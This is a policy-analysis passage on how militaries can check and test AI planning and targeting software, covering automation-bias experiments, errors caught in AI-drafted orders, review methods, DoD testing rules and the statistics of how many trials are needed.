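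*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from an AI system. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

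Approval rates show which source people trust, but not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An explanation might help a reviewer find a mistake, and according to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But an explanation might also make a bad recommendation more convincing. If software chose an infrared weapon without any weather data, its explanation could still be accurate in stating that the target was valuable and that the weapon usually destroys such targets.

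In a third experiment, AI advice had no measurable effect. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, and used a mouse to aim a simulated remote weapon. A stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

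Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right choice. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

However, the trainees didn't always judge correctly by sight. If the published results come from a standard logistic model, trainees in one set of clips made the right choice about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Accurate labels could have helped them a great deal. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Where trainees were right about half the time, correct labels could have raised or lowered that figure by roughly ten percentage points without producing a statistically significant result.

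The results probably differ because the participants had different reasons to rely on the advice. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger and had been warned about the labels. The cadets had only seconds to look at each aircraft and were told that some advisers were well tested. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve a strike that might kill civilians, so wrongly refusing may have felt safer than wrongly approving. Refusing a plan may not feel as safe, because a brigade that has to move at 10 p.m. needs one by then.

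### Why checking a plan is harder

The cadets knew where to look because they had a guide to three features of an aircraft. An officer checking a plan has to find an error that could be in any of several hundred entries, or could be an omission, such as a missing order to hold the bridge. The West Point experiment couldn't test whether people notice when a machine has left something out.

The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who starts by reading the software's plan has no answer of their own to compare it with. Working one out first would check the plan much better, but it would take much of the time the software was supposed to save.

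Another difference is the quality of the advice, since the AI was wrong in half the West Point trials. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers might therefore be less careful with a good planning tool than the cadets were with an unreliable one.

The experiments also tested individuals, but staff in a headquarters follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if following those procedures means trusting software more than its accuracy warrants, bad recommendations can get through even when the person following them has no automation bias. They think this explains Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generated targets in Gaza, better than automation bias does. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to judge each target. Kahn and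 colleagues believe those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

A German experiment was closer to staff work. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles, about a third of which were unrelated to the attack. Some had an AI tool that could search and summarise the articles, while the others had an ordinary keyword search.

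The participants with the AI tool gave better answers, and their probability estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources, so the tool doesn't seem to have given them false confidence. It also showed them the source text behind its answers, which made checking easier. This is good evidence that AI can help people who have too much to read and too little time, but finding information in news articles is a different skill from finding a fault in a finished plan.

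None of these studies planted known errors in an AI-written plan and counted how many of them officers found, so they can't show which row of the table on bad COAs is closest to reality.

### What staffs caught in training

Besides the wrong travel times, the brigade staff from the 101st Airborne Division found wrong unit names, inverted phase lines and invented control measures in its AI-written drafts at Fort Polk, according to the Modern War Institute essay. Control measures are the lines, points and areas that a headquarters marks on a map to coordinate its units. They include phase lines, which units use to report and control their progress. A mistake in a control measure could put a battalion in the path of its own side's artillery.

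The section chiefs caught these errors because they accepted nothing the AI produced until they had checked it. They knew what the order should say because they had planned the operation themselves, and they could compare names and control measures with the division's order. If the AI had proposed the whole COA, they would have had to work out what it was meant to do before they could judge whether it would work.

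The essay gives no count of the errors, and a staff can't report errors it missed, so we can't tell what proportion the staff caught. One of the three authors is the brigade's innovation officer, so the assessment isn't independent. The essay does show that a disciplined staff with several hours can catch many kinds of mistake, including some that look convincing, but not what would happen if the same officers had 16 minutes.

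*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a classroom exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College. A student group without an intelligence officer used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The group fed it 40 new reports one at a time. By the end, Claude gave one course of action a 60–65% chance and another a 30–35% chance.

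The students gave more weight than Claude did to the enemy's bridging equipment, which suggested a serious attack along the second route. They let Claude continue without correcting it and used its assessment as a second opinion.

Noll and McConnell say that the students caught a discrepancy, but they don't report which course of action the enemy was following in the scenario, so Claude may have been right. Its final report listed the bridging equipment as a reason to take the second route seriously, so Claude and the students disagreed only about how much weight to give it. The students could at least see the disagreement because the report set out the evidence for each option.

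### How to make review more effective

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's mistakes. The essay is about lethal engagements and reports no experiment, but its reasoning also applies to plans. An officer with two minutes to check a plan will catch more if somebody has already dealt with the errors that don't need an officer's judgment. None of the studies above tested the following remedies on military plans, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic and on what went wrong in practice.

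The simplest remedy is to ask for fewer COAs. Suppose the software's COAs are viable 70% of the time and an officer has 12 minutes, enough to spend one minute on each of 12 COAs or four minutes on each of three. If the short check catches 30% of bad COAs and the long one catches 80%, a COA that passes has a 23% chance of being bad after the short check and an 8% chance after the long one. Three COAs will usually be enough, since at least one would be viable 97% of the time if their faults were independent. They may share a fault, however, so the three should be distinct ideas.

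Automated rule checks can remove many errors before an officer sees the plan. A program could compare every unit name and control measure with the division's order, and recalculate every travel time from the distance and speed. These checks would probably have caught most of the kinds of error found at Fort Polk. But any rule-based program has gaps, so officers need to know what it covers. An "all checks passed" message might make them less careful, just as the claim of extensive testing made the cadets more willing to change their answers.

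The software should also state its assumptions and where they came from. If the plan lists "12 boats, from Monday's equipment report", an engineer who knows that two boats tore their hulls last night can correct it in seconds without reading the rest. Noll and McConnell's group told Claude to cite its sources, and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. These instructions are sensible, but software with no information about the weather won't list clear skies as an assumption. A headquarters can decide in advance which headings every plan must include, because a blank beside "weather" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a well-written paragraph.

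Checklists can help officers find omissions, as they help evaluators, but a tired officer may simply tick every box. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. A good checklist would therefore ask the officer to calculate when the missile teams and the enemy reserve will arrive and write down both times, rather than tick a box marked "timings checked". Ten such questions might take ten minutes, which is a small part of a brigade's 12 hours but most of the time available to a battle manager.

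AI can help write the questions too. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to generate difficult questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This use of AI is fairly safe because a bad question wastes a minute, rather than putting an error into the order as a bad answer can.

A second reviewer helps most when the two officers notice different things. If each catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. But some errors are hard for everyone. If half the errors are easy and each officer catches 95% of those but only 45% of the hard ones, each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%. Reviewers with different specialties should do better than two with the same training. The Fort Polk officers also recommend naming the person who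 must validate each type of document, so nobody assumes someone else has done it.

Two reviewers working separately can also estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose the first finds eight errors and the second finds six, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so a reasonable guess is that the six errors are about half of all the errors, which would make 12 in total. Together the reviewers found ten, which leaves about two in the plan. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss errors that are hard to see.

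## What testing would be needed before operational use?

Before a headquarters relies on planning software, it needs to know how often serious errors remain in the order after officers have checked the plan. No published test of a US military planning tool appears to measure this. The US military has nevertheless given more than 100,000 people an AI system that supports planning, and the military's detailed rules for testing AI exclude the language models that can draft plans.

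### Which tools are already in use?

Colonel John Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. According to Henley, the Air Force plans to move tools to classified networks once the sprints have validated them. A tool that did well with DASH 3's unclassified data would still need testing with the real figures.

Other software, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, is already in service. Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps staffs choose targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that every US combatant command has it. One component proposes weapons for each target, much like the "match effectors" tools in DASH 2. Users can also weigh response options, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

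Officials have published figures for Maven's use and speed, but these don't show how many of its recommendations were right. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a senior Pentagon official said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. An Army officer at an exercise in Morocco told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his headquarters made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years ago.

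Thunderforge is closer to deliberate staff planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale AI had won a prototype contract for it and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to receive it first. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* describes the Indo-Pacific headquarters preparing to use it against a simulated enemy, but no results from that exercise appear to be public. Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for Scale AI in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, say that Thunderforge's AI agents "will be designed to" test courses of action in thousands of simulations overnight, which suggests that this capability was unfinished in January 2026.

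GenAI.mil is a general portal that offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI office calls it the department's official enterprise AI platform (CDAO, 2026). An officer could ask one of these models for three COAs even if nobody had tested it for that purpose.

Some staffs already use AI on real planning documents. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes a November 2025 meeting at which four teams used three AI tools to help develop the command's campaign order for 2026. Staff members verified the output, but the account doesn't give the number of errors they found.

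The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for at least one newer system, but doesn't appear to have published any results. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes the system as software that scans intelligence and gives commanders a set of options within seconds.

It is also hard to tell who would answer for a failure. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, lists only its two top officials on its website. In November, spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

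### Which rules apply to planning software?

The Pentagon's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The most relevant binding rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing means trying a system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it.

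The manual requires much of the testing that a planning tool needs. Testers must withhold some test data from the developers, evaluate the people and the software as a team, and consider what would happen if the system made a mistake. They must also assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

However, the manual excludes generative AI, including LLMs, until test procedures for it mature. An optimiser that recommends weapons appears to fit the manual's definition of AI, but the manual does not cover an LLM that writes the whole plan. The exclusion may also affect Maven, since sources told CBS News that users interact with it through Anthropic's Claude, an LLM. If so, the manual would cover Maven's image recognition but not the part that answers an officer's questions.

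The AI manual's parent rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers operational testing of the department's systems in general. It should still apply to an LLM planner that the department buys through its acquisition system, but without the AI manual's detailed procedures. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still listed the instruction and its manuals on its web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in July 2026.

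DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, probably doesn't apply to most planning software. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets that an operator has selected. A program that drafts a COA for an officer to approve is neither. The directive could apply if a headquarters connected the program to weapons and its target choices went straight to them. But even when the directive doesn't apply, a bad plan can send a battalion into its own side's artillery fire.

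Other US guidance is advisory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide when and where their forces may use AI decision aids, that units certify regularly, and that people who use such aids in lethal operations have formal qualifications.

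The UK's closest equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It binds the ministry and covers more than weapons. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include reliability and traceability, but they don't set a maximum error rate for planning tools. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What should the tests include?

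Each part of a test programme should be able to expose a particular kind of failure:

| Part of the programme | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Definitions of "viable" and "serious error", fixed before the first run | Judges relax the standard after seeing the results |
| Scenarios the developers have never seen | The software does well only on familiar problems |
| Human planners with equal information, preparation and suitable experience | The software leads only because the humans had a handicap |
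| Full modelling of weather and logistics | Plans work only in clear skies or with unlimited supplies |
| Missing, outdated and deceptive reports | The software treats guesses or enemy tricks as facts |
| Errors planted in otherwise sound plans | Officers approve faulty plans that look normal |
| Independent judges who don't know who wrote each plan | Judges favour one side |
| Separate trials of the software, the humans and the team | Officers make good plans worse, or the software misleads them |

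A serious error might be one that would make the mission fail, put troops under their own side's fire, or break a restraint such as the ban on shelling the town. Testers have to define the term before grading, because a claim that fewer than 1% of plans contain serious errors means little if the judges can decide afterwards what counts. For this reason, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues froze their checklists before they graded any model.

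Unseen scenarios have to pose problems that need a new solution. In the bridge mission, for example, a flood could close the approach road. Moving the mission to another river and renaming the units would not be enough, because the same solution would still work. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data, and says the set should include conditions unlike those in training.

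Evaluators can test how software handles bad information by changing one fact at a time in the bridge scenario. In one version, two of the 12 boats have torn hulls, and good software would plan with ten. A second version omits the boats' condition, and the software should request this information or state an assumption. In a third, the enemy sends a false radio message that its reserve has withdrawn, and the plan should still keep a drone watching the reserve. If the software fails only one version, the evaluators know which fact caused the failure.

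The manual also recommends combinatorial testing, which systematically covers combinations of conditions. If ten conditions, such as visibility and river level, have three settings each, they can combine in 59,049 ways. About 15 well-chosen scenarios can include every possible pair of settings. These scenarios would probably expose a planner that chooses infrared weapons in cloud, but could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. They also can't show how often the software will fail in practice, because real operations don't contain the same mix of conditions.

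Trials of the software alone, officers alone and officers using the software as a team measure different things. Suppose 85% of the software's courses of action (COAs) are viable, compared with 70% of the officers' and 80% of the team's. The software helps these officers, but they are also rejecting or spoiling some of its good plans, so better training might help. If the team scored only 65%, the software would be making the officers' plans worse, even though it planned better than they did.

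Evaluators would need about 200 independent COAs each from humans and AI to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between viability rates of 80% and 90%. Humans took 19 minutes per COA in DASH 3, so their 200 would take about 63 hours of crew time. Evaluators should spread that work across many crews, because one crew would repeat its own habits in all 200 plans.

Evaluators can measure how well human review works by planting errors in plans. If they hide 50 serious errors in different plans and officers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If 3% of the software's COAs contain a serious error, that interval implies that between 0.3% and 1% of all its COAs would pass review with a serious error.

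The officers will be more alert if every second plan contains a planted error than if errors are rare. But if only one plan in 30 contained an error, officers would have to check 1,500 plans to encounter 50 errors. At two minutes each, that is 50 hours of checking, or two hours each for 25 officers. A brigade plan takes much longer to check, so evaluators would probably have to accept fewer errors and a less precise result.

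### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a planning tool produces n COAs without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need enough trials to make a clean run unlikely if the rate were 1% or more:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1% takes 299 trials with no error found. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume that the judges notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, showing that the rate is below 1% takes 373 trials with no error found.

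A test can allow one error, but it then needs 473 trials to support the same claim. Evaluators have to choose this rule before testing begins, because adding trials each time an error appears would make it easier for a bad tool to pass.

Good software can also fail a test that allows no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% requirement, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors would distinguish better between good and bad tools.

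The trials must be independent, which rules out counting each of the 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems that two vendors' systems generated in DASH 2. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of solutions, m is the number per problem, and ρ measures how closely results on the same problem resemble each other. With 300 solutions per problem and a ρ of only 0.1, the 6,000 solutions are worth about 194 independent ones, which is too few for the 1% claim even if none contains an error. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 40. If all the solutions to each problem succeed or fail together, they are worth 20, and 20 clean trials show only that the error rate is below about 14%.

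Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues deal with the same problem by averaging a model's repeated briefs on each crisis before calculating the margin of error, so extra briefs on the same crisis don't count as extra crises.

At 20 problems per sprint, the Air Force would need 15 sprints to run 299 different problems and about 150 to run 3,000. Live exercises can't supply that many problems, so most trials of the software alone would have to be simulated. The scenarios would need to differ in substance. Live exercises with free-thinking opponents could then test whether the simulated results also hold outside simulation.

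A viability score for one planning step is also weak evidence of how well the whole process works. If each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects the failures, the whole process succeeds about 67% of the time (0.97¹³). A 97% success rate for the whole process would require a success rate of about 99.8% at each step.

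Testing the steps separately to that standard would take about 1,280 trials without a failure for each step. Testing the whole process would take only 99 to show that it succeeds more than 97% of the time, and would also reveal errors in passing information between steps. Separate tests are still useful for finding which step caused a failure.

### Approving one task at a time

An army doesn't have to approve planning software for everything at once. It could start with tasks whose results officers can easily check, and require stronger evidence as checking gets harder:

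| Task | What limits the damage | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Extract tasks and deadlines from an order | Officers can compare the list with the order | Omission rate on unseen orders |
| Recalculate travel times and supplies in a human plan | The staff still has its own plan | Accuracy when some inputs are wrong |
| Draft COAs for a staff with several hours | The staff wargames each COA | Human baseline and planted-error trials |
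| Rank COAs for a battle manager with a few minutes | One quick check | Serious error rate of the top-ranked COA, and team trials under time pressure |
| Carry out several steps without review in between | A check at the end | Trials of the whole process |

Before each approval, the software could run alongside a real staff during exercises without anyone acting on its output. Evaluators would then have a human plan and a machine plan for the same problem, although the officers would have to finish their plan before seeing the software's.

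The table puts calculations before proposals partly because evaluators can test calculations more convincingly. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models are lacking. For example, evaluators can measure how long a boat takes to cross a river, but they can't establish what a particular enemy commander will do next, however many trials they run.

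Approval should apply to a particular version of the software, with particular data and users. A new AI model may make different mistakes even if it makes fewer. Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 300 scenarios and the new one on nine, with only four in common. The update has fixed eight problems and introduced five. Officers who have learned to look for the old problems may miss the new ones.

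Frequent retesting also gives bad software more chances to pass by luck. A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without one. If the vendor submits 14 updates that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Evaluators should publish failed attempts as well as successful ones and add new scenarios for each round.

The Department of Defense manual requires program managers to decide in advance what will trigger more testing after a system enters service. Obvious triggers include a new model, a new data source, or a new kind of operation, such as a river crossing when evaluators have tested the tool only on land movements. The manual also calls for monitoring and ways to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. A headquarters would need to keep that earlier version working, which may be difficult if an outside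 company runs the model and decides when to retire it.

Incident reports can reveal errors too rare for testing to find. If one COA in 1,000 contains a serious error and headquarters produce 6,000 COAs a month, about six will contain one. Reports should cover plans that officers corrected in time as well as those that caused harm, and record the software version, its data and the officers' changes. The total number of plans also matters, because ten reports from 100 plans are much more worrying than ten from 10,000.

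CSET recommends that an officer in each unit collect error reports, as the services already do for accidents. But people can report only the errors they notice, so a headquarters should also pick some approved plans at random each month and have specialists check them thoroughly.

A register of AI uses would help investigators find every headquarters affected by the same fault. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes how Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys equipment for the service, will log every AI use in an Air Force registry. The command must also meet the criteria for each phase of its AI plan before it starts the next. The plan covers the command's AI use in general, but the same approach could work for planning tools.

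### Would this much testing take too long?

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, argues in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board might therefore be able to waive parts of the test manual, but not testing that Congress requires.

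In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks. Under the strategy, the department would instead learn through use, by giving operators new tools, collecting feedback within days and updating the software quickly.

There is a good case for moving quickly. Human planners make mistakes too, and a brigade staff does not have to produce 299 sound plans before it goes to war. Suppose 10% of human plans contain a serious error, and a tool would cut that to 6%. If a group of headquarters writes 100 plans a month, a six-month delay would mean 24 more plans with serious errors. The delay could also give an enemy time to field a better planning tool.

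But early use could also do harm. If the tool raised the share of faulty plans from 10% to 14%, using it six months early would cause 24 more faulty plans. An army can find out whether the tool raises or lowers that share by comparing it with a human staff. Approving the tool would be reasonable if it made fewer serious errors than the people it would help, even if it still made some.

Software also needs closer testing than an individual officer because a fault in a system with 100,000 users could affect many headquarters on the same day. An enemy who discovered that the software always mistook a certain kind of decoy for a real target could use it against all those headquarters.

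Operator feedback is valuable but mostly exposes faults that operators can see. They will quickly report a program that crashes or gives a travel time of zero. They are much less likely to report a plausible plan that is missing a refuelling stop, especially if nobody carries it out. Quick updates based on their comments could therefore make the software easier to use without making its plans much safer.

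Much of the testing could be quick. If the software takes a minute per course of action, it can finish 299 scenarios in about five hours. If two judges each spend 20 minutes on every course of action, grading takes about 200 hours, or 20 hours each for ten judges. That fits within the 30 days the Pentagon allows for adopting a new model. Writing the scenarios would take much longer, but evaluators could start before the software was ready and reuse some scenarios for later versions, as long as the developers hadn't seen them. Trials with officers would also take longer, but might be necessary only after larger changes to the software.

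GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommends a similar approach to testing in general. It says programs should involve testers when planning purchases, test repeatedly during development, and keep getting input from users. Errors are usually cheaper to fix if testers find them before the design is final rather than just before deployment.

Even fast testing requires enough testers. An article on SoylentNews (2026) cites a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office. The cut could lengthen the delays he wants to remove, or make programs rely more on their vendors' own tests.

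The argument for speed is strongest in a crisis. If the bridge brigade had two hours to plan instead of 12, its commander might reasonably use a partly tested tool, because a rushed human plan could be worse. The commander could still reduce the risk by having the software calculate boat trips and look for unassigned tasks, while the staff chose the plan and checked any change the software proposed.
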